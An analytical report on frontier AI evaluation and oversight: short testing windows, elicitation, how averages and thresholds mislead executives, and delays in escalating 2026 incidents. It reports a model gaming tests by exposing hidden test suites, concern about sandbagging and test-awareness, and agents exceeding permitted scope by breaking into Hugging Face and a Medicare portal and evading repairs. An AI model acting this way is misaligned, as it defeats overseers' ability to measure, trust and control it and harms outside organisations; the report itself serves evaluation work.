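All the press coverage relies on one article with unnamed sources, so repetition by several outlets doesn't add evidence, though eight people is a fair number for a story of this kind. OpenAI's reply is reasonable for the quick tests. A computer can run thousands of questions overnight, and a lab that automates its tests should need less time than it did in 2023. Automation helps much less with custom fine-tuning or work with outside experts, the tests the sources said had suffered. OpenAI could have shown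 that the checkpoints were "nearly identical" by publishing scores for both versions.

Anthropic has also given outside testers little time. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only one week, and specify that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week for Sonnet 4.5. They also report that the EU Code treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most model evaluations, so a shorter window isn't automatically a breach. These cases date from 2025, and practice may have changed since. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that doesn't necessarily give evaluators more time for each test.

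### What a short window rules out

With three weeks or less, Charnock and colleagues argue, testers can usually find only the obvious problems. They can try basic prompts, run public benchmarks and make simple attempts to get past the safeguards. They usually can't:

- design a new test for an ability they didn't expect
- adapt an existing test or build special software around the model
- repeat tests that failed for technical reasons

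A short testing window does the most harm to elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Testers tend to start with the prompts and software they used on the previous model, which may not suit the new one. If the new model fails a task, they need time to work out whether it lacks the ability or whether a tool was broken, the instructions were unclear or the model ran out of allowed steps. A tester with two days left will probably record a failure and move on. Most errors from a short window therefore make the model look weaker than it is, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

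Rushed testing can also overestimate a model's capabilities, because testers might not read enough of the test record to notice reward hacking. Charnock and colleagues expect more time to reduce both overestimates and underestimates.

METR's typical process takes at least one to two weeks, so a one-week window would force it to leave something out even if nothing went wrong. Repeat runs are an obvious thing to cut, but cutting them widens the margin of error. At a 40% pass rate, 200 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 33% to 47%. A lab that acts at 45% couldn't tell from that result whether its model's true pass rate was above or below that threshold.

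The start of the testing window also matters. If testers receive access on Monday but the connection doesn't work until Wednesday, a five-day window shrinks to three. A lab should count from the first successful test run and add back any days lost to faults on its side.

### The case against a long window

Longer testing windows take up lab staff time and may delay a release. The model might also change so much during 20 business days that the version testers have is too different from the one the lab releases. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk, although they generally favour more time.

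Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, or 21 more than a one-week window, so the longer window means testing a version of the model that is 21 days older. If ability doubles every 120 days, the newer version would have about 2^(21/120), or 1.13 times, the older one's ability. The longer window is therefore worth having if three more weeks of work would raise the measured ability by more than 13%, which is a fairly low bar when the first week allowed only basic prompting. But the doubling time describes progress across the industry, and a model in the middle of reinforcement learning could change much faster. A lab whose quick tests show a large gain over those three weeks should take the objection to testing an older version seriously.

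The lab can avoid most of the trade-off by sending testers updated versions as it makes them, with a list of what changed. Testers can develop their methods on the first version and spend the final days rerunning them on the last one. They should also keep access to the first version so that, if a score changes, they can tell whether the model or their methods improved. An embedded evaluator, with continuing access to unreleased models, would have less need for a fixed window.

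If the launch date really can't move, there are still ways to get more out of a short window:

- **Agree on terms early.** Charnock and colleagues suggest using common standards and appointing one person at the lab to handle the evaluation. Contracts and security checks should be finished before access begins.
- **Practise on an earlier model.** Testers can fix faults in their software and decide how they will score difficult cases before the new model arrives.
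- **Give deeper access.** When testers can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words, they can estimate some results more precisely than by collecting many answers.
- **Share internal results.** Testers can then concentrate on gaps in the lab's own work, though they might also come to share its blind spots.

Deeper access takes skill and time to use. The deepest level that Charnock and colleagues describe lets outside testers inspect a model's internal activity and retrain it by their own methods. Few teams could do much with that access in five days. The researchers suggest this level for major leaps in ability and for cases where deployment depends on the results. Labs should also be most willing to wait in those cases.

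Testing only after release is a bad substitute for testing before it, although it would remove the pressure on the launch date. Outside testers would use the public product, where safeguards can hide the model's full ability and usage limits may prevent enough runs for a reliable score. Customers would already have access to any dangerous capability the testers found.

### Tests that cannot be fast

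Some questions take months to answer, no matter how long testers are given. The clearest example is whether a model helps a novice do biological work they couldn't otherwise do. A model may answer written questions about laboratory methods very well, but a person following its advice could still contaminate a sample or misread an instrument, so testers need to have people try the work.

Hong and colleagues ran a trial of this kind with novices from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Recruiting participants takes time, and a trial also needs a comparison group that works without the model. Any laboratory work adds time for supplies to arrive and cells to grow. More staff could speed up the scoring but not the cell growth. The models in the trial were at least five months old at publication, and eight months old if participants used the same ones throughout. The organisers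 would have known the results before February, so the publication date doesn't show how soon a lab could have used them.

The Frontier Model Forum estimates that testing a specific obstacle takes much less time, from a few days to a couple of weeks. A small study might show that a model can correct one common mistake in a protocol, but not whether novices would complete a long series of steps, because they might fail at a stage nobody thought to test.

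A lab can't hold every release for a trial that takes a summer. OpenAI treats laboratory studies as "deep dives", which provide further evidence on what its automated evaluations found. If the automated results stay below their warning levels, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model hasn't reached a threshold and recommend no further action. If the group needs better evidence, it can ask for a deep dive. This saves time, but if the automated evaluations miss a practical skill, the group might never ask for the slower study that would have found it.

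Slow trials are more useful when labs run them ahead of need and use them to work out what the quick scores mean. Suppose a model scores 60% on a written laboratory test, and a trial finds that the model gives novices no meaningful help. The lab then has some basis for treating another model that scores 60% the same way. If a new model scores 75%, the old trial no longer applies and the lab should start another. It should do the same when a model gains a relevant new feature, such as the ability to use a camera to watch someone work. Labs should therefore start a slow trial when quick scores rise during development, because a trial that begins when the company sets a launch date will almost certainly finish too late.

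A negative trial result can also be misleading, because a small trial may miss a modest benefit, and novices with little practice using AI models may get less out of them than a determined person would. The lab should state how large an effect the trial could have detected, just as it should state the margin of error on a quick test.

### When testing stops

Both OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some of their testing in 2026. OpenAI did so after the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. Hacking evaluations depend on running code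 and using tools, so they were presumably among the work most affected.

On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, so it restricted testing at a time when it particularly needed results. By August 18, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation workloads had still not been moved to more secure systems, a process in which OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 1 the company had gathered more evidence, run additional evaluations and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It's not clear whether the restrictions delayed this conclusion.

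OpenAI's 11-day halt after the September 20 incident, which IT之家 reported, also stopped evaluations of its most capable models. An interruption that long would take up all of a one-week testing window and about two-fifths of a 20-business-day one.

The suspensions were probably right. In a dangerous capability test, evaluators have a model attempt what the lab fears, often with many of its safeguards off, so a weak test environment can cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. But pausing tests lengthens the evaluation lag, which has the same drawbacks as any other delay if training or internal use continues.

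A lab should therefore decide in advance what other work will stop if testing is interrupted, and extend the testers' window by the number of days lost. It should also keep a second secure environment ready for its most important evaluations, because one security failure can cut off all the results if every test runs on the same systems.

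## What averages, thresholds and interim reports hide

Even when testers finish an evaluation on time, executives rarely read the full record. They read a summary, and shortening a correct result can make it misleading. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) says that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. The guidance covers how models behave when a request could lead to harm, not what they are capable of, but its advice on reporting also suits capability evaluations.

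Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure*, suggests asking of any result what the test measured and which claims that measurement supports. In her example, a model can find errors planted in a published laboratory protocol, but this isn't direct evidence that it could help a person work out why a real experiment failed. A summary can lose this distinction by changing "finds planted errors" to "troubleshoots experiments".

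### Averages over tasks and domains

Suppose a lab compares a new model with its predecessor in four areas. The scores are invented.

| Area | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 30% | 62% |
| Biology | 45% | 40% |
| Chemistry | 42% | 38% |
| AI research | 43% | 40% |
| Average | 40% | 45% |

The hacking score more than doubles, but the average rises by five points, which looks like ordinary progress. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that two models can perform alike on general benchmarks even when one has improved in a narrow area that matters for risk.

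The same thing can happen inside a single area. Suppose a hacking evaluation has 200 tasks, of which 180 are routine and 20 require the model to carry out a whole attack. The old model passes 90% of the routine tasks and none of the hard ones, or 81% overall. The new model does equally well on the routine tasks but passes eight of the hard ones, or 85% overall. By the formula in the previous section, the margin of error on that four-point difference is about seven points, so the lab might dismiss the difference as luck. On the hard tasks alone, luck would produce a split as uneven as eight to zero only about three times in a thousand.

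A lab should choose these groups before it sees the scores. If analysts search through 20 groups for a surprising change, they will probably find one by chance. Each group also needs enough tasks. With 20 tasks and a 40% pass rate, the margin of error is more than 20 percentage points either way. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and 1,000 for simpler ones. It also recommends scoring each dimension separately and breaking out results by severity. That document covers the effects of AI on users' wellbeing, but a hacking evaluation would benefit from the same breakdown.

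Averages can exaggerate danger as well. If an attack has four steps and a model succeeds at each of the first three 90% of the time and at the fourth 5% of the time, its average success rate is 69%, but its chance of completing all four is under 4% if the steps are independent. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes a biology exercise from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. A team of experts on phages, viruses that infect bacteria, submitted the report with the highest composite score, but no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Someone who saw only the composite scores would miss the low feasibility scores, which are the best reason to doubt that the plans would work.

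An average over attempts doesn't show how likely an attacker is to succeed eventually, which depends on how many attempts they get. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. That matters a lot if the attacker can see which try worked and failed tries have no consequences. Business Standard reports that, under Anthropic's guidance, a model similarly fails a whole simulated conversation if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. A model that answers appropriately 98% of the time would get through ten independent replies without a failure only 82% of the time.

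### A range reduced to one number

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a single number can leave out. On its software tasks, METR (2026) detected more cheating than it had seen from any other public model in the same test software. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the secret tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% task horizon depended heavily on how it scored these attempts.

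| How METR scored cheating | 50% task horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The last estimate is at least 24 times the first. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do tasks it might have managed honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so that estimate's upper limit is about five and a half years of full-time human work. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

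A briefing that gave only "11.3 hours" would follow METR's standard method but still mislead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. Adding the confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours would not fully fix this, because the interval covers only the uncertainty left after someone has chosen a scoring method, and it excludes both of the other estimates, 71 and 270 hours. The lab in the earlier example, which acts when a result reaches 21 hours, would act on the 71-hour estimate but not on the 11.3-hour one.

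METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so it would be wrong to tell executives that the 11.3-hour score showed the model was below the threshold. The trend is also poor evidence against a sudden jump in capabilities, because a jump would be a departure from the trend.

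All three scores leave out what the cheating might reveal about the model. Gaining access to a hidden test suite is minor hacking, and doing it against the rules of the task is a warning about the model's behaviour. A report to executives should describe these attempts however the testers scored them.

METR used a better order for a summary in its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It first wrote that the model's 50% task horizon was between 75 and 350 minutes, then gave the point estimate of 162 minutes. With this order, readers who remember only the first figure will remember a range.

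The success rate a lab chooses to report can matter as much as the scoring method. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's task horizon as four hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, the highest METR had measured at the time. At 80% success it was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Reporting only one of these figures would hide either the record at 50% or the lack of progress at 80%.

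In METR's curve, each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by the same proportion. The model's success rate falls from 80% on 27-minute tasks to 50% on tasks of four hours and 49 minutes. That is about 3.4 doublings, so each one cuts the odds by about a third. If the curve continued at that rate, the model would still succeed 20% of the time on tasks of about 52 hours. METR had far too few long tasks to confirm this, but the calculation shows why the right success rate depends on the use. A company that wants to hand work to an agent needs the 80% figure, while 20% may be enough for an attacker who can try again after every failure.

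These scores are also specific to a version of the test. In January 2026, METR's Time Horizon 1.1 update expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). A chart comparing Claude Opus 4.5's original score with GPT-5.6 Sol's should label the task set used for each.

The phrase "AI speed-up" can cover very different measurements. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Benchmark scores for the company's models had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate. An executive who saw only one of these figures, labelled "AI speed-up", would have a poor idea of what was happening.

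### "Crossed" and "not crossed"

A threshold helps a lab act on a score, but it gives the same label to models with very different chances of being above it. The model in the previous section passed 40% of 200 tasks, and the lab's action level was 45%. If nothing else were known about the model, there would be about a 7% chance that its true pass rate was above that level. If it had passed 20% of the tasks, the chance would be negligible. Both results would appear in a summary as "not crossed". If three dangerous abilities were each as close to the action level as the 40% score, and the errors were independent, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one had crossed it.

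Anthropic concluded that using Claude Mythos 5.2 internally did not double the pace of the company's overall AI research and development, the level at which a threshold applied. thezvi disputes this, citing a point estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When analysts fitted the estimate 100 times, 32 of the results were two or more. That is hard to reconcile with a confident "no", although it doesn't mean there was exactly a 32% chance that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

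Anthropic's conclusion has some support. The estimate measures how much faster its models are improving, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, so the part caused by AI could be lower than 1.88. The version METR tested was also stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. But these are reasons to say that the result was close and the evidence disputed, which the words "not crossed" leave out.

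According to thezvi, Anthropic updated a filing for investors the day after the release to say that it had met the threshold, reversing its earlier conclusion. The underlying evidence had hardly changed in that time. Anthropic based the new conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, because the rule applies when the company "observes or expects" a set degree of acceleration.

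A label also doesn't show how serious the consequences are. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Executives need both judgments, because they may not prepare for the next model if they see only "low risk", and may overestimate the immediate danger if they see only "threshold crossed". METR had also questioned whether Anthropic's February report adequately supported its conclusion about automated R&D risks.

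As with early checkpoints, a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one. On that view, reporting that a model has not crossed a threshold always means only that the evaluators did not see it cross. Clear failures on well-designed tests should still count for something, as most labs would probably reply, but how much depends on how well the testers elicited the model's abilities.

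*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives examples of how poor elicitation can be. Meta ran hacking tests on one of its models, and when other researchers repeated them with better methods, performance on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but its tests had not shown this. The article also compares results on part of a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, so the gap between the two teams' scores for that model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

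Labs could make the label more useful by splitting "not crossed" into "ruled out" and "not ruled out", and by stating the distance to the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that closeness to a threshold can be a reason for deeper tests. Labs can also report how much a result has changed since the previous model. In Anthropic's biology exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Claude Mythos 5.2, up almost 80% from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. The classification stayed the same, and thezvi complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what number would have changed it.

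### Combining several tests

Labs usually run more than one test for each dangerous ability, so someone has to decide what mixed results mean. Suppose a lab has four independent tests, each of which catches a dangerous ability 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe models. The chance that all four miss a dangerous model is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, and the chance that all four clear a safe one is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

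| The lab escalates if | Dangerous models caught | False alarms on safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Any test flags | 99.8% | 34% |
| At least two flag | 97.3% | 5.2% |
| At least three flag | 82% | 0.4% |
| All four flag | 41% | 0.01% |

The four rules use the same tests, but one rule misses more than half of all dangerous models. Under the first rule, the lab should escalate if a report states that "three of four tests found no concern", even though that wording sounds reassuring.

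Requiring two flags before escalating would be the best compromise for ordinary product defects, but the right rule here depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one model in ten is dangerous, escalating on any flag catches about 2.6 more dangerous models per thousand tested than the two-flag rule does, and raises about 262 more false alarms. It is worth doing if missing a dangerous model is more than about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems likely when a false alarm means another week of testing and a miss could help someone build a biological weapon. The lab would need enough staff to investigate the alarms, though, or people will start dismissing them.

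The 99.8% figure is much too optimistic for real tests, because real tests aren't independent. They often use the same software around the model and the same elicitation methods, and if those are weak, every test will underestimate the model. They may also share a grader. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warning that AI graders can overlook harmful information and favour longer answers and models from the same company.

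A model that recognises a test can affect many results at once. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari describes Anthropic's concern that models might "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on assessments of dangerous abilities, either because a person told them to or by their own choice. OpenAI uses fixed tests and has models continue from real, anonymised conversations in a simulated setting. Models may spot the artificial parts of either, so the two kinds of evidence may share a weakness.

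Suppose that, in the example, 15% of dangerous models evade all four tests because the tests share a weakness, and that each test catches about 94% of the rest. Each test still catches 80% overall, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem. But escalating on any flag now catches only 85% of dangerous models, so the lab would miss about one in seven while believing it missed one in 600.

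Adding a fifth test of the same type would barely help. The lab would do better to replace one of the four with a test that fails for different reasons, such as a trial with human participants or work by an outside team that builds its own software. Test results can still be useful when models are aware of being tested. In a study by OpenAI, models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were useful for ranking models even though they were a poor guide to exact rates.

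### Reports that arrive in stages

Quick tests finish first, so executives may read "no threshold crossed" on Monday and get the slower results two weeks later. In principle the order shouldn't matter, because the same results lead to the same estimate. For one of the tests above and a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, a clear first result lowers that chance to 2.4%, and a flag from a second test then raises it to 16.5%. If the flag comes first, the chance rises to 47%, and the clear result then lowers it to 16.5%. But someone who has spent two weeks thinking of the model as safe may treat a later flag as a nuisance, and a clear result that follows a flag may come as a relief.

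Psychologists call this tendency to stay close to a starting point anchoring. In a well-known experiment from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked them to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65, although the number obviously had nothing to do with the question. An interim test result is relevant to the final one, so readers have much more reason to rely on it.

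A 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock is closer to the situation in a lab. Participants read the evidence from a murder case in different orders, and what they read early had too much influence on their verdicts. This effect disappeared when they knew before reading that they would have to justify their judgment, but not when they were told afterwards. The participants weren't executives and the case wasn't technical, but a lab could easily try the same remedy by telling its leaders, before the first interim report, that they will have to explain their final decision in writing.

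Interim reports also lose information as people pass them on. Suppose a tester writes that a broken tool may have lowered the hacking score. The report goes to a team lead, then to a safety committee and then to the chief executive, and the caveat has an 80% chance of surviving each handover. The chance that it reaches the chief executive is 0.8³, or 51%. If the tester had five such caveats and each survived independently, all five would arrive less than 4% of the time. Raising the rate to 95% per handover would give a single caveat an 86% chance. Sending the tester's own report straight to the chief executive would also help, because it removes two of the handovers.

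The 80% is an assumption, and there seems to be no published measurement of the rate at any lab. The general pattern has experimental support. In 2015, Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier had chains of ten people pass along information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial agent. The messages became shorter and less accurate along the way. People also reshaped them to fit what they already believed, which influenced the next person's judgment. A caveat that contradicts what a manager expects is therefore probably less likely than average to be passed on.

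Sometimes information is withheld deliberately and for a good reason. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk but not much of what supported them. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. The redactions limited what the public saw, but Anthropic's leaders may have seen everything. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss so that readers would at least know what was missing, and this would also work for reports inside a lab.

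Another kind of staged report describes only what has changed since the previous model. Anthropic structures its argument about misalignment risk this way for Claude Mythos 5.2. thezvi likes the format but worries that the company could dismiss each small change and rely on an old argument for too long. If every release were 15% more capable than the last and the lab called each change modest, the fifth report would describe a model twice as capable as the one in the original argument. A lab should make the whole case again every few releases.

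### The Columbia briefing

The best-documented example of a condensed technical briefing is from the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's left wing during launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage and presented their analysis to mission staff on slides. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth on February 1, killing all seven crew members.

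The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined one of those slides in its 2003 report, drawing on an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on the presentation of information. According to the slide's title, test data indicated "conservatism". The word referred to the choice of models for predicting the damage, but readers could take it to mean that the real damage would be less than predicted. The engineers noted only at the bottom of the slide that the foam might be 640 times larger than the pieces in the test data (later analysis put it at 400 times). They were therefore using the model far outside the range in which anyone had checked it. A manager then summarised the briefing aloud for the senior mission team, without the slides.

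The Board concluded that condensing an engineering analysis to fit a slide inevitably loses information, and that key explanations drop out as the analysis moves up an organisation. It could easily see how a senior manager might read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives.

One close parallel at AI labs is METR's warning that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Like the warning at the bottom of the slide, it would be easy to leave out of a briefing that opened with "11.3 hours". A chief executive needs to know that a test is outside its reliable range before seeing the score.

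The comparison is weaker in other respects. The slide was one of several problems at NASA. Managers were used to foam strikes from earlier flights and didn't obtain the wing images engineers had asked for. Even a perfect slide might not have changed their minds. The crew were also already in orbit, whereas a lab that hasn't released a model can usually wait for better evidence. Investigators had access to NASA's slides and meeting records, but no lab has published the equivalent, so outsiders can't tell whether a condensed briefing has ever led to a bad release.

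### A one-page decision report

Executives will keep asking for summaries, so a lab should decide in advance what a summary must contain. Anthropic's November guidance covers part of this. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes the company's three priorities as defining what a test should measure before running it, checking AI graders against human judgment, and reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell real improvements from noise. Anthropic also recommends documenting the test configuration, because even the order of the answer options can change scores. *Declare and Justify* (2024) says developers should state and justify the main assumptions behind their evaluations.

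The example below uses invented results for the June 30 launch in the previous section. The executives meet on June 26.

| Item | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The action and its date | Release to all customers on June 30 |
| Version tested | The exact version, and how it differs from the one people will use | Saved June 2. The release version, saved June 20, scored 1 to 7 points higher on quick tests |
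| Result age | Days since engineers saved the tested version | 24 days |
| Range | The range before the point estimate, the effect of scoring choices, and the level at which the lab acts | 33% to 47% of hacking tasks, estimate 40%. Counting six cheating attempts as successes gives 43%. The lab acts at 45% |
| Finding | Crossed, ruled out or not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Tests not finished | What is missing and when it is due | Outside evaluator's long hacking tasks, due July 3 |
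| Main assumption | What would have to be true for the finding to hold | The testers' prompts and tools brought out the model's full ability |
| Strongest contrary evidence | The best reason to doubt the point estimate | After a tester repaired a broken tool, the model took over the mock network in three of ten attempts |
| Dissent | Who disagrees and why, in their own words | Head of cyber testing: "I would wait for July 3. Those tasks use the repaired tool." |

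Most rows in this example look acceptable on their own. The estimate is below the action level, the gain between versions is within the lab's eight-point limit, and only one set of tests is late. But if the gain on the quick tests also applied to hacking, the release version would score around 44%, and counting the cheating attempts as successes would take it past 45%. Someone who received these facts in three emails over two weeks might not combine them.

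The head of testing should write the page, and the full results should accompany it. A manager can add a recommendation underneath without editing the text above. When new results arrive, the lab should issue a new version that marks every change and keeps each caveat until the person who raised it agrees to remove it.

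## How long findings have taken to reach leaders and outsiders

Even a well-written report has to reach someone in time to matter. Since labs don't publish how long routine results take to reach their leaders, the closest dated evidence comes from incidents in 2026 in which models acted outside their permitted scope during tests or training. A lab can lose time at four stages:

- noticing, which ends when someone at the lab has evidence of the event
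- understanding, which ends when someone recognises what the evidence means
- escalating, which ends when a person with authority to act knows about it
- disclosing, which ends when the people affected, and then the public, know about it

### Six cases from 2026

The Hugging Face dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Many of the Medicare dates come from government emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. "Unknown" means the table's sources give no date.

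| Case | Event | Lab noticed | Lab's leaders knew | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 19, and linked to Hugging Face on July 20 | Unknown | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, and OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | Unknown, but by September 23 | September 10 | September 23 |
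| OpenAI, German wiki | By June | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but moderators were deleting pages in June | September |
| OpenAI, New South Wales government | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Within 48 hours | By October 6 |
| Anthropic, three companies | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | July 30 |
| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |

Hugging Face announced its breach five days after it began, but the public learned of OpenAI's role only after ten days. The Medicare breach took 97 days to become public, and Google's case and the earliest of Anthropic's each took at least three months. The column for leaders has the fewest entries, although it matters most for deployment decisions.

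### Hugging Face

OpenAI took eight days from July 11 to notice that something was wrong and one more to connect the problem to Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face that same day and publicly disclosed its role the next day, so most of the ten-day delay came before OpenAI had noticed the problem.

OpenAI's July 19 alert concerned activity on its own systems. On July 16, Hugging Face had announced an attack, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI conference talk, reports that after the alert OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI's investigators had found. It learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI was also lucky that Hugging Face had noticed the attack, because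 otherwise OpenAI might have taken much longer to understand its own alert.

The delay is also much longer if it is counted from the first warning. OpenAI's technical report describes three:

- **Around May 26:** an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and identified the message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
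- **July 5:** a second alert followed a server outage. Responders took the server offline, and OpenAI had rebuilt it by the next day. Hacking evaluations resumed on July 7.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Yet one team had seen it 40 days earlier, and on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier. Staff noticed the board quickly, so the delay must have been in understanding and escalating what they saw. The two are hard to separate, because on-call staff who saw the messages as an odd way of solving a test would have had little reason to escalate them.

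OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Acting on the May sighting would have given the team about six and a half weeks. That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of acting in May, because agents got around the July repairs within two days and might have got around earlier repairs too. But leaders who knew the whole history might have kept the evaluations off instead of only repairing the server.

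Stopping the activity also took time. OpenAI reported that all work involving this family of models had been shut down by July 23, but then found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29. A lab measuring its own delays should record both when someone gave an order to stop and when the order took full effect.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12, up to 55 days after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company found the breach during a review that followed the Hugging Face revelations. OpenAI would presumably have taken longer to notice the breach without those revelations.

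OpenAI then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, bringing the total to 84 days (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave two reasons for the wait at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said the company wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said staff had treated the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*).

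The first reason suggests that the breach took time to understand, and the second suggests that staff didn't escalate it to senior leaders. The reasons don't show how much of the 29 days each accounts for. A lab can avoid much of this kind of delay by sending a first notice before it has a full explanation. OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August which system its model had entered and when, and sent the technical details later. Kwon accepted this, telling the inquiry that it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

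The email also went to a poorly chosen address, an inbox for security tips from the public. It arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, Australian time, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The responsible minister's senior advisers heard about the breach on September 17, and the prime minister's office on September 19. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on September 23, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

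Of the 97 days between the breach and that announcement, OpenAI took up to 55 to notice the breach and 29 to report it, and the Australian government took 13 to tell the public. A lab can't control how long a government takes to tell the public, but it can agree on a contact in advance, ask for confirmation that someone has read its report, and phone if no one replies within a few hours.

### The other cases

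OpenAI's agents also wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, whose moderators began deleting pages in June. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits by people or entities linked to OpenAI web addresses. Outside researchers took this as evidence that employees had found out and shut the agents down. If they were right, OpenAI noticed and acted well before it publicly confirmed the incident, which it did only after the researchers had published their findings. Their inference doesn't show who inside OpenAI knew.

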